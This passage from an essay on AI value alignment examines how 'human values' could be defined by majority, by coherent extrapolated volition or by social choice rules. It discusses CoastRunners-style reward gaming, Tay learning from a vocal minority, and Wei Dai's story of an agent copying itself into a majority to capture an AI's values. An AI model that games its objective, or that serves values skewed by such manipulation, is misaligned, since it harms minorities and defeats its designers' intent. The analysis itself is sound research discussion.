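# Majority and minority in the definition of human values: who counts, how copies count, and what standard decides

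## What has to be settled before "human values" means anything

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) act according to human values. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. They note that most technical discussion is about one person and one AI system. But billions of people want different things, so a proposal to give an AI "human values" has to state whose values it means, how much each holder counts, and what the AI should do when holders disagree.

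The simplest answer is the majority definition, under which a group's values are those that more than half of its members hold. This sounds democratic, but it excludes values held only by a minority. If minds can be duplicated, it would also let one agent decide what counts as "human values" by copying itself until it was the majority. Other definitions count only a population fixed in advance, use the values people would agree on after reflection, apply a standard that doesn't depend on how many people hold a value, or combine values in a way that gives minorities some weight.

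These definitions matter to engineers because of value learning, in which an AI infers what to aim for from people's choices, judgements or minds instead of being given a fixed goal. Fixed goals tend to go wrong because a system can meet the goal as written without doing what its designers wanted. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to avoid writing the goal down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers choose a numerical reward and the system finds behaviour that earns more of it. The inverse method starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so the method also needs assumptions about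 how rational the person is.

Even if all that were solved, the AI would still need a dataset. Gabriel asks whether it should draw on the conduct of everyone, everyone except sociopaths, or moral experts, if such people exist and others can recognise them. A learning algorithm turns examples into a goal, but it cannot show that the examples came from the right people, so value learning needs a definition of human values before it starts.

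### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious definition is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal for what an extremely capable AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was, and giving him box A would not help him.

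An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if she knew more, considered more arguments and understood herself better. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, treats these as separate ways to extend a mind. The example of Fred's boxes requires only more knowledge. More arguments would change the mind of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. To illustrate self-understanding, Yudkowsky has Fred decide to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so if he hated less and saw his own motives clearly, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

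CEV does this for everyone now alive. The AI models each person, works out what they would want under the extrapolation, and acts only to the extent that most of these extrapolated people would want the same thing. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent any AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everybody would want that, but it should not intervene over pizza toppings, since there may be no agreement at all about them.

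In Yudkowsky's account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He supposes that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into one particular future. He gives no formula for either rule, and later in the same essay he says both may belong to the society that CEV could go on to design, rather than to the procedure it starts from. The essay therefore doesn't specify what CEV would do with a given split of opinion.

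Coherent extrapolated volition specifies a group (existing humans), a way of determining their values (extrapolation) and a way of combining the results (broad agreement). The designers choose all three, and Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum divides the designers' choices into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is membership in the baseline population, the group whose values the AI takes as input. Measurement is how the AI finds out what each member values. Aggregation combines the members' values into one set that can guide action. Baum treats CEV as a case of social choice, which means deriving group decisions from individual views, as voting and markets also do.

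An example with 100 agents shows how much depends on each choice. Sixty hold values A and 40 hold values B, and no AI can act fully on both. Within each group, the agents agree on every question. This case favors the majority definition, because the same 60 agents form the majority every time. When voters are less uniform, majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If one voter ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. No such cycle can arise among the 100 agents, so if the majority definition fails for them, it fails for some other reason.

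The question of standing is who should be among the hundred. Baum notes that about a quarter of living humans are under fifteen and that elections routinely exclude children. Suppose that 25 of the hundred are children and that 23 of them hold A. Without the children, B wins by 38 to 37, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding 21 agents who hold B to the original hundred also reverses the result, from 60 to 40 for A to 61 to 60 for B. Baum's candidates for standing include psychopaths, future generations, animals, ecosystems and AIs, and some of those groups could far outnumber living humans.

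The 60 to 40 split depends on how values are measured. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, a car that gave her a questionnaire would save energy, and the makers of either could claim to have found her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future. The rates ranged from minus 6% to plus infinity, and much of that spread seems to come from the researchers' procedures. A negative rate means that a later benefit counts for more than the same benefit now, and an infinite rate means that it counts for nothing. If the figures for the hundred came from a questionnaire, and eleven of the sixty who chose A live as though they held B, an AI that watched conduct would find 49 for A and 51 for B. Extrapolation is another way of measuring values, and people disagree about whether it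 would leave any split between A and B.

Somebody then has to combine the values. If each person gets one vote, A wins. If strength of feeling is added up, B wins once its average holder cares more than one and a half times as much as the average holder of A, since 40 × 1.5 = 60. That sum needs a common scale for how much different people care, and Baum points out that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything, which could make both totals infinite. An AI that learns a little from every conversation weights people by how often they talk to it, whether or not anyone chose that rule. If each holder of B talks to the AI twice as often as each holder of A, B outweighs A by 80 to 60. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned its vulgarities this way, from a vocal minority who kept talking to it. An AI modeled on CEV might find too little agreement to act on where A and B conflict, and so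 take no action there.

It is less clear where to settle what counts as one agent and how much weight each agent gets. Baum discusses the copying of AIs under both standing and aggregation, and a designer could deal with it at either point, by excluding the copies or by reducing the weight of their votes. People can disagree about weights even without copies. A commenter on the Arbital entry imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for every living person, Carol, who is rich and wants weight to match current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants weight for future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these proposals stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. The figures 60 and 40 are already based on equal weights, as Alice proposes, since they count each agent as one unit and all units as equal.

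### Why the group cannot set its own terms

Baum argues that designers cannot, at the outset, leave these choices to the AI or to the people themselves, because the choices concern *how* the AI or the people would arrive at an answer. Democracies have faced the same problem. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, under rules that already determined who could vote.

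Suppose the hundred agents vote on whether the holders of B should have standing, and everyone sides with their own camp. If all hundred vote, the answer is no, by 60 to 40, but if only the forty holders of B vote, it is a unanimous yes. Each result is correct for its electorate, but neither shows who should vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls it circular to settle such questions by appeal to society's aggregate values, since "society" here means the individuals who have standing.

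Gabriel also concludes that social choice processes seem unable to settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. He cites Baum for this, so his conclusion is not independent support for the argument. He also cites the theorems that began with the economist Kenneth Arrow, which show that any rule for consistently ranking outcomes from individual rankings violates some very mild condition of reasonableness. Designers who work from rankings alone therefore have to choose among imperfect aggregation rules.

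Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial reply to Baum's argument, since it allows CEV to rewrite itself. CEV begins with humanity as it exists today, and the extrapolated majority may then decide, on the next round, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Different starting points might even lead to the same outcome, in which case the designers' first choice would hardly matter. Baum's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that designers must pick a starting point, not that the outcome depends on which one they pick. But Yudkowsky did not claim to know that the starting points converge. He also allowed for a bad case in which the procedure shrinks its own membership, with 80% of extrapolated humanity voting to disenfranchise the other 20%.

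### What people value and what is worth valuing

Even if every question about standing, measurement and aggregation were answered, the word "values" would still be ambiguous. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe two senses. In philosophy, value generally means what ought to be promoted in the world. This sense is normative, and no survey could settle it, because the respondents might be wrong. In the design of technology, a working definition is "what is important to people in their lives". This sense is descriptive, and a good enough survey could establish what falls under it. Baum uses the word descriptively and accepts that even "torture puppies every other Saturday" is among society's values if some member of society holds it.

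People who call for aligning AI with human values tend to slide between the descriptive and normative senses of "values". Engineers need the descriptive sense because it gives them something to measure, but listeners approve of the project because "values" suggests things worth having. In Gabriel's formula, an AI that aligns with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". The first half is normative, but the quoted phrase turns it into a fact about what somebody believes. Gabriel acknowledges that in practice an AI can only align with beliefs about value, and he gives reasons for wanting this that don't depend on the beliefs being true, such as that a shared morality helps people cooperate.

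The literature on CEV is also inconsistent about whether CEV describes what people would want or sets a standard for what is right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that "A CEV has no moral authority", but Arbital later presented it as the "literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with a superintelligence that its makers could align perfectly. The Arbital entry connects description to norm through a theory of what moral words mean, on which asking "What is right?" amounts to asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. A reader who accepts this theory can infer what is right from facts about minds, but one who rejects it gets only a prediction about what people would want.

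Suppose that most of the hundred agents value A and that an AI should do what is valuable. It doesn't follow that the AI should pursue A, because the first premise is about what the agents value and the second is about what is worth pursuing. The argument needs another premise to connect the number of agents who value A with A's worth. One candidate is that many people judge better than one. Seth Baum replies that this requires a standard of "better" from outside the group; without one, it means only that the group agrees with itself. Another candidate is that designers would act unfairly if they imposed their own views on everyone else. That may be a good reason to hold a vote, but it doesn't make A valuable, and the designers still impose their views on who votes and how. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that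 combining people's views cannot replace the weighing of moral considerations and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight.

The choice of premise matters a good deal to the forty who hold B. Designers who appeal to the judgement of crowds are telling them that B is probably a mistake, while those who appeal to fairness are telling them only that they were outvoted.

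## The majority as the measure of a group's values

The majority definition makes A the values of the hundred agents, since more than half of them hold it. The definition requires more than half of the whole group, including members who have no view. Suppose 45 agents want an AI to leave old forests standing, 40 want it to clear them for farms, and 15 don't care. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes simple majority rule, which compares the 45 with the 40, from absolute majority rule, which requires more than half of everyone. Simple majority rule would keep the forests. The majority definition works like absolute majority rule, so the group has no value on this question. The two rules agree when every member prefers one of two options, as with A and B.

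"What most humans value" can also mean an average, a median or the most common view, and each of these can differ from what a majority holds. Suppose five people say what share of public money should go to protecting wilderness, and their answers are 0, 0, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The average is 15 percent, which nobody proposed. The most common answer is 0, with two supporters. The median, which has as many answers above it as below, is 5. No answer has three supporters, so the majority definition gives no figure. The median comes closest to a majority choice, because if everyone prefers figures closer to their own, 5 percent wins a two-way vote against any other figure. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median wins in this way for any odd number of voters whose preferences follow this pattern on a single scale.

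The most common value system can be the one that most people like least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes an electorate in which 34% of voters rank three options x, y, z, another 33% rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 33% rank them z, y, x. Option x gets the most first-place votes, but 66% of voters rank it last, and y would beat it 66 to 34 in a head-to-head vote. Likewise, an AI that adopted the world's most common moral outlook could adopt one that two-thirds of people consider the worst available.

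### May's theorem

There is a strong formal argument for majority rule when a group has only two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1952) proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four mild-looking conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes. It must be anonymous, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. It must be neutral between the options, so the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote. And it must be positively responsive, so a shift of votes towards an option never hurts that option and breaks any tie in its favour.

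The example of the hundred agents shows why only majority rule meets these conditions. If 50 agents vote for A and 50 for B, and then everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But the new vote is also 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before. Only a tie stays the same when reversed, so 50 to 50 must be a tie. If one agent then moves from B to A, A wins 51 to 49 by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as more agents switch to it, including at 60 to 40. By neutrality, B likewise wins whenever it has more votes.

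In May's theorem, voters report only which option they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. The anonymity condition also requires the rule to ignore differences between voters, such as how well informed they are or how much they stand to lose. The result therefore depends only on the number of votes on each side. Giving a minority more influence than its numbers provide means dropping one of May's conditions, usually anonymity, which prohibits giving some voters' votes more weight than others'.

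Majority rule is neutral, meaning that it favours no option over another. This is reasonable when the options are two parks or two candidates, but less reasonable when they are to hurt a minority or leave it alone. Criminal juries deliberately depart from neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that requiring a supermajority to convict favours acquittal, and that the presumption of innocence may justify this.

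May's theorem also takes the list of voters as given, so it can't determine who belongs on the list or whether a mind and its copies get one vote or many.

### Equal respect

Anonymity resembles the moral idea that each person's view deserves the same weight. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decision on this ground. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes him as writing that the method "involves a commitment to give equal weight to each person's view" when a group has to select one view as its own. Waldron starts from the observation that people disagree about justice and rights, often reasonably, but still need common decisions. According to Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Waldron holds that political justification in large and diverse deliberating bodies cannot go beyond fair majoritarian procedures, because insisting on anything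 more substantive would fail to respect the disagreement. Waldron (2014) asks why appeal court judges, who are supposed to be experts, also settle their disagreements by majority vote.

Eisgruber asks how equal respect leads to majoritarian legislatures. The question matters because other procedures also treat people equally. The hundred agents could draw one name from a hat and adopt that agent's choice. Each agent would have the same chance of deciding, and B would win 40% of the time. May's theorem doesn't exclude this lottery, since it covers only rules in which the votes alone determine the result. Someone who prefers a majority vote to the lottery needs a reason beyond equal treatment, for instance that the vote disappoints fewer people.

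Even if equal respect leads to majority decision, that is only a way of choosing what to do. When a parliament passes a tax by 60 votes to 40, the tax takes effect, but the forty still oppose it and can campaign to repeal it. The vote doesn't show what the forty value. Defining a group's values by its majority goes further, because it counts the sixty's view as the view of all hundred. If an AI then acts on that view permanently, the forty also lose the chance to reopen the question, and that chance is part of what makes losing a vote tolerable.

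### Condorcet's jury theorem

Another argument for majorities is that they tend to be right. List's *Democracy, deliberation, and voting* explains that May's theorem concerns the fairness of the procedure, while Condorcet's jury theorem concerns the reliability of the outcome. Condorcet imagined jurors deciding whether a defendant is guilty, who err independently and each have the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. Under those assumptions, a majority of an odd-sized jury is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

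The effect is large even when each juror is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the probability p that a juror is right is 0.55. With three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. With 101 jurors, at least 51 have to be right. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), or about 84%, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from 101. With 1,001 jurors, the probability is above 99.9%.

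The same arithmetic shows how strongly a particular split supports the majority's answer. Suppose A and B are rival answers to a factual question, equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount, so only the margin matters. A vote of 60 to 40 raises the probability of A to about 98%, but a vote of 51 to 49 raises it only to 60%. In a population of eight billion, however, a 51% majority has a margin of 160 million people, and the formula implies that it is almost certainly right. That conclusion is not credible, because the formula assumes that people judge independently, and they learn their views from the same parents, teachers and scriptures. If everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority's answer is only as reliable as the judgment of those leaders.

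The assumption that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong can also fail, and then adding jurors makes the majority less reliable. If each juror has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 jurors is right only 16% of the time, and that figure falls toward zero as the jury grows. Finding out whether people do better than chance on a given question requires some way to check their answers. A later confession or DNA test may provide that check for a verdict of guilt, but it is much harder to say what could provide it for the question of whether animals matter as much as people.

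Condorcet's jury theorem supports treating a majority as evidence of a truth that exists independently of the vote. Seth Baum said any appeal to the judgement of crowds requires such an outside standard. The theorem can't support the claim that majority opinion makes a value right, because every majority would then be right by definition and calculating the 84% would be pointless. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend A therefore accepts that sixty people could be wrong and forty right.

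A utilitarian argument for majority rule does not need such a truth. If each person gains one unit of utility when the decision goes her way and nothing when it doesn't, majority rule produces the highest total because it satisfies the most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumes equal stakes. It also reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces the highest total. The argument therefore supports giving everyone an equal vote only when their stakes are roughly equal.

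### Majorities that do not add up to a value system

All these arguments concern a choice between two options, but a value system ranks many things and answers many questions. Suppose three people rank what an AI should protect when it can't protect everything. Ann puts privacy first, then safety, then free speech. Ben's order is safety, free speech, privacy, and Cleo's is free speech, privacy, safety. Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to free speech, and two prefer free speech to privacy. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it leaves the majority with no first choice.

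An AI that had to act anyway could hold the votes one after another, but the order would then determine the result. If the first vote is between privacy and safety, privacy wins and then loses to free speech. If it is between safety and free speech, safety wins and then loses to privacy. If it is between free speech and privacy, free speech wins and then loses to safety. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. How often such cycles would occur is uncertain. They are likely in a large electorate if every possible combination of rankings is equally probable, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

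Voting on separate yes-or-no questions causes problems even when the individual votes contain no cycle. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most voters can be on the losing side of most issues. Miller's example has five voters and three issues, which could be whether an AI may tell white lies, help people gamble, and report its users' crimes.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Result |
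|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes, 3–2 |
| Gambling | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes, 3–2 |
| Reporting crimes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes, 3–2 |

The majority votes yes on all three issues. But voters 3, 4 and 5 each voted no on two of them, so three of the five people lose on most issues. The same five people could instead choose between two packages, yes to everything or no to everything. If each cares equally about the three issues, voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer the all-no package, which matches their views on two issues rather than one, so it wins by three to two. The majority definition thus gives opposite answers depending on whether it is applied to values one at a time or to whole systems of values, and it doesn't specify which designers should use.

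Miller shows that a slightly different set of votes can leave no voter who agrees with the majority on all three issues. An AI that assembled "human values" question by question could end up with a system of values that no human holds.

### A solid majority and the people outside it

Shifting majorities make it hard to say what a group values, but they also protect people from losing on every question. Voter 3 loses on gambling but wins on white lies, and voters who disagree on one question may be allies on the next. Miller remarks that these complications may make majority rule less troubling as a political institution, since a society split into permanent winners and losers has trouble keeping its legitimacy. A solid majority, whose members agree on every question, makes the group's values easier to state but leaves the minority without this protection.

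Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals a very powerful AI should have, tests group decision rules on a case in which 51% of people form a solid majority and would mildly like the other 49% to be hurt. The 51% don't need this for their own safety or prosperity.

The case counts against the many rules that meet the Condorcet criterion. These rules always choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in two-way majority votes, when one exists. A primer from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago argues that Condorcet voting reflects voters' preferences better in several respects than the methods now in common use. Never choosing an option when most people would rather have a particular other one also has an obvious appeal.

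Let h be the outcome that the 51% rank first, in which the AI hurts the minority. All of the 51% prefer h to any other outcome, such as one in which the AI leaves everybody alone, and at most 49% prefer the other outcome to h. So h beats every other outcome one-on-one, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and every rule that meets the criterion must choose it. Even a compromise that the 49% all rank first and the 51% rank a very close second would lose to h by 51 to 49.

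The proof does not depend on how severe the harm is or how weakly the majority wants it. If each member of the 51% majority gains one unit from h and each member of the minority loses a hundred, the group as a whole loses 4,849 units for every hundred people, but the result is the same. The proof requires only that the 51% share a first choice, not that they agree on everything. If they do agree on everything, the same people will also win the next question.

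Yudkowsky's version of CEV asks for broad agreement, so a bare majority would presumably not be enough for it to act. A higher threshold like this could answer the objection that 51% is too small a share to define human values, but it protects only minorities large enough to block a decision. If the AI acts when 80% agree, a hated group of 30% can block action against it, but a hated group of 10% can't.

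Cederborg concludes more broadly that a group is a different kind of thing from its members, and that serving the group may be bad for them. He compares the group to a person who wants to move her mind into a computer and doesn't care whether any of her cells survive. An AI that understood her correctly and did as she asked would destroy every cell. The comparison shows that doing what a group wants can harm its members, but not that it always does. A rule that let each member veto harm to herself would make such harm less likely, but it would no longer be majority rule.

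### Counting votes and adding up suffering

An older thought experiment looks similar but relies on a different rule. *Jews and Nazis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a world of two groups. One only wants to be left alone. The other is decent and rational in most respects but hates the first and can't stop. The post asks whether total suffering would fall if the second group numbered in the billions and sent the first, a handful of people, to camps. It presents the puzzle as a version of the "1000 Sadists problem", in which a convention of sadists argues on utilitarian grounds that the pleasure of so large an audience outweighs the pain of one person tortured on stage. Several commenters objected to the post's labels for the two groups, and one replaced them with N and J.

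This argument adds up welfare instead of counting votes, which gives the victims some protection. If a prisoner loses 1,000 units and each hater gains one, the camps raise the total only when there are more than 1,000 haters for each prisoner. Under majority rule, the haters need only outnumber their victims by one. But adding up welfare can also harm a minority that a vote would not, if a few people want something badly enough. Both methods count the wish to hurt someone, whether or not it should count.

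Some commenters rejected the conclusion that satisfying a large enough majority could justify exterminating a minority. One denied that satisfying a preference is good in proportion to the number of people who have it, and made an exception for preferences he strongly condemned. He also thought that satisfying the same preference in each additional person adds less value. Another suggested promoting only positive values, such as health, knowledge or happiness, and giving no weight to the rest. But one commenter accepted the conclusion even for himself. He would endorse his own extermination if enough people suffered sufficiently because he existed and nothing else would relieve them. His consistency is admirable, but it gives the rest of the minority no reason to agree. The commenters who rejected the conclusion relied on a judgement about which preferences deserve satisfaction, and they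 didn't reach it by counting how many people held each preference.

John Stuart Mill raised a related worry about democracy in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that "the will of the people" means in practice the will of the largest or most active part of the people, who may wish to oppress the others, so those who exercise power are not always those who live under it. Mill therefore thought that individuals need protection from the majority as much as from a king, and that this "tyranny of the majority" can work through prevailing opinion as well as through law. The phrase "human values" can similarly present the values of a majority as those of everyone. Under the majority definition, an AI that served the 51% could truthfully report that it was carrying out humanity's values, even though humanity includes the people it harmed.

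### Why elections are a poor guide

Democracies have long used majority voting, and most of them do not hurt 49% of their citizens. A defender of the majority definition can fairly ask why an AI should be different. Part of the answer is that oppression is expensive. Suppose each member of the 51% would give up an hour's pay to see the minority hurt. Soldiers, prisons, lost trade and the risk of a revolt would cost each of them far more than that, so their mild preference never becomes policy. Constitutions also protect minorities by putting certain rights beyond the reach of an ordinary vote and giving courts the power to enforce them.

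Cederborg replies that a sufficiently powerful AI would do the policing itself and resistance would fail. The majority would give up nothing, so ill will worth only an hour's pay would be enough for it to act. This objection assumes an AI far stronger than anyone who might oppose it, and it is much weaker against a system that the minority can switch off, sue or decline to use. But CEV was a proposal for an extremely capable AI, and past elections are little evidence about that case, because in elections the majority has always had to give something up for what it did.

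A constitution doesn't fix the definition either, because it restrains a majority only if some institution can refuse what the majority asks, and an AI whose goal is the majority's values has no reason to refuse. Even Waldron's defence of majorities doesn't cover Cederborg's case. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) opposes letting judges overrule legislatures, but his four assumptions include working democratic institutions and a society committed to rights, whose members disagree about what those rights are. Cederborg's case fails the assumption about commitment to rights, because the 51% aren't committed to the rights of the 49%.

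Designers could supply the missing limit themselves. Gabriel argues that it may be necessary to build constraints into AI against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even if those practices have wide support in their society. He describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation", but warns that it may be hard to guarantee respect for them in a system that learns by maximising a reward. Such a constraint would exclude h from the options put to a vote, which means giving up May's neutrality between outcomes. Its authority would also have to come from somewhere other than the majority, since the 51% would vote to remove it.

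## When one agent copies itself into a majority

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai published a short story about a man who single-handedly creates a majority that wants to hurt everyone else. The story is set in 2045, when Dr Evil is racing the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to build the first AI with human intelligence. The institute's AI will start to carry out CEV in a week, too soon for Dr Evil to build a rival, but he has learned to scan a brain and run it as software. This produces an upload, a digital mind with the original person's memories and character. CEV gives all humans equal weight, and an upload of a human surely counts as human, so he plans to upload himself and make a trillion copies.

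Dr Evil has room to store only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses them. A trillion identical files take up little more space than one. But coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might count identical copies as a single individual, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so they just fit. When CEV starts, there are a trillion Dr Evils and about 8 billion other people, who have about 0.8% of the total weight.

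The trick also works among the hundred agents. With 60 for A and 40 for B, suppose one holder of B makes 30 copies of herself. B now leads by 70 to 60, although nobody has changed their mind. If the designers require a larger majority, she can make more copies. A total of 200 copies gives B 80% of the population, and 5,900 gives it 99%. Drawing one name from a hat doesn't prevent this either, because the chance of drawing her or one of her copies rises from 1 in 100 to 31 in 130 with the first 30 copies.

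### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Every human has the same weight.
2. An upload of a human is a human.
3. Each copy is a separate individual.
4. The humans who count are those who exist when the AI starts.

If all four premises are true, anyone who can copy herself can have as large a share of "human values" as she can pay for. None of the premises looks foolish, but a designer who wants to avoid this outcome has to reject at least one.

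Equal weight is the anonymity condition of May's theorem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) offer some support for the second premise in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They suggest testing any arrangement between humans and digital minds against two principles. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status whether they run on neurons or chips, and however they came into existence. On these principles, the copies' interests don't matter less because the copies are software or because a machine produced them. One reader of the story wanted to count only people conceived without technological help, and accepted that this would exclude everyone conceived by IVF.

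The third premise is easiest to accept once the copies live apart, since each then remembers things the others don't and could survive if the others were deleted. As for the fourth, elections count the voters who are alive on election day, and Yudkowsky's CEV likewise starts from the people now alive.

The argument also assumes that the copies want the same thing, which several readers doubted. If each Dr Evil wants to rule the universe himself, he has created a trillion rivals, and CEV acts only where wishes agree. The 8 billion might then win because their wishes are more coherent. But this depends on Dr Evil wanting power for himself in particular. If he would be content for *some* Dr Evil to rule, or if he wants to destroy the world, all trillion copies agree. Copies of a holder of B who wants old forests left standing would also agree, since she doesn't care which copy gets the credit.

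Other readers hoped that extrapolation would make Dr Evil less evil, so that his copies would want to undo the fraud. That may be so, but a designer can't rely on it. The reply in the discussion was to assume that he stays evil however much he reflects.

### A bug in the universe or in the definition

One reader accepted the conclusion and called the problem "a bug in the universe" instead of a bug in CEV. Once most conscious beings are copies of Dr Evil, he argued, it is important to give Dr Evil what he wants. He compared Dr Evil to a utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for such a being.

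Comparing Dr Evil's copies to Nozick's monster is a little misleading. In *Questions about and Objections to* *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being who outweighs humans with many beings who do so collectively. Dr Evil is a case of the second kind, because he has a trillion copies and none has a stronger claim than an ordinary person. That makes the conclusion harder to dismiss, since someone who denies that Nozick's monster could exist has no similar reason to deny that there could be a lot of people.

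The reader who blamed the universe still thought it would be bad to let Dr Evil copy himself, since everyone else would be worse off. Another reader proposed that the AI should commit itself to killing all the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them, so that nobody who understood its code would try it, and utility would go up. Wei Dai asked whose utility. If the AI adds up everybody's preferences and the copies hold 99% of the weight, killing them makes the total much worse, so an AI that tries to maximize the total has no reason to carry out the threat. The designers would have to build the threat in, based on values they held before the copies existed.

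Wei Dai had come to suspect that the philosophy behind CEV was seriously wrong, and he offered the story as further evidence of this, not as an example of a technical flaw to patch. He identified that philosophy as preference utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences added together.

We can accept that the copies matter without accepting that they decide what human values are. If 31 copies of a woman are in pain, they may well need 31 doses of painkiller, but it doesn't follow that their opinion about forests deserves 31 times the influence it had before the copying. The need for painkiller is a matter of moral status, which means that a being's interests count in their own right, while influence is a matter of standing. Shulman and Bostrom give an example that separates the two. Suppose digital minds get 99.99% of all resources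 and humans get the remaining 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans it might be 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make the total so large. The plan gives great weight to the welfare of digital minds without relying on a count of their votes. If they had votes in proportion to their numbers, they could vote to take away the humans' 0.01%.

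### Copying without fraud, and murder

A rule against cheating would not be enough, because an agent could become a majority without trying to cheat as Dr Evil does. One reader gave the example of a scientist who has never heard of CEV. To solve a hard problem, he splits into trillions of branches, each of which examines one hypothesis, and he merges or discards the branches when one of them finds the answer. If CEV starts while he is working, there will be trillions of him. He hasn't tried to influence anything, so we can't use his intentions to decide how many votes he should have.

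Birth rates raise the same question more slowly. Suppose the holders of B have three children per couple, the holders of A have two, and all the children keep their parents' values. After one generation the forty holders of B have become sixty, and after two they outnumber the holders of A by ninety to sixty. Wei Dai asked why Dr Evil's increase is any less legitimate than those that various groups achieved in earlier centuries. A voter takes about twenty years to raise and may well grow up to disagree with her parents, whereas a copy is ready at once and certain to agree. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital reproduction to compress centuries of human population change into a fraction of a lifetime. These differences in speed and reliability explain why nobody worried much about the definition before, but they don't show that a majority produced by large families is a better guide to human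 values than one produced by a computer.

Dr Evil could also gain a majority without copying himself, by killing people who disagree with him. Among the hundred agents, killing 21 holders of A gives B a majority of 40 to 39. A rule about copies doesn't prevent this, because no copies are made. Only a rule that keeps counting the dead would prevent it, and such a rule has to fix the population at some earlier date.

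### Why copies are not extra jurors

If each voter is right 55% of the time, the 60 to 40 vote for A made A about 98% likely to be correct under Condorcet's jury theorem. If the 30 new copies also vote, B leads by ten votes, and the same formula gives B about an 88% chance of being correct. One person seems to have overturned a nearly certain result without learning anything.

The mistake is to treat each copy's vote as new evidence. A juror's vote is evidence because she is more likely to cast it if it is right than if it is wrong. A fresh copy votes as its original did whether that vote is right or wrong. Anyone who already knows how the original voted therefore learns nothing from the copy's vote, and should multiply the odds by 1 instead of by 0.55/0.45. Without the copies' votes, A is again the more likely answer.

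Copies can provide new evidence after they split, as the scientist's branches do by each testing a different hypothesis. But the branches all share whatever the original got wrong before he split, so a thousand of them will usually tell us less than a thousand strangers. Anyone who defends majorities because they tend to be right therefore has a good reason to reject equal weight for copies. That reason isn't available to someone who defends majorities on the ground of equal respect, who has to decide whether the copies hold 31 views or share one.

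### Counting identical minds once

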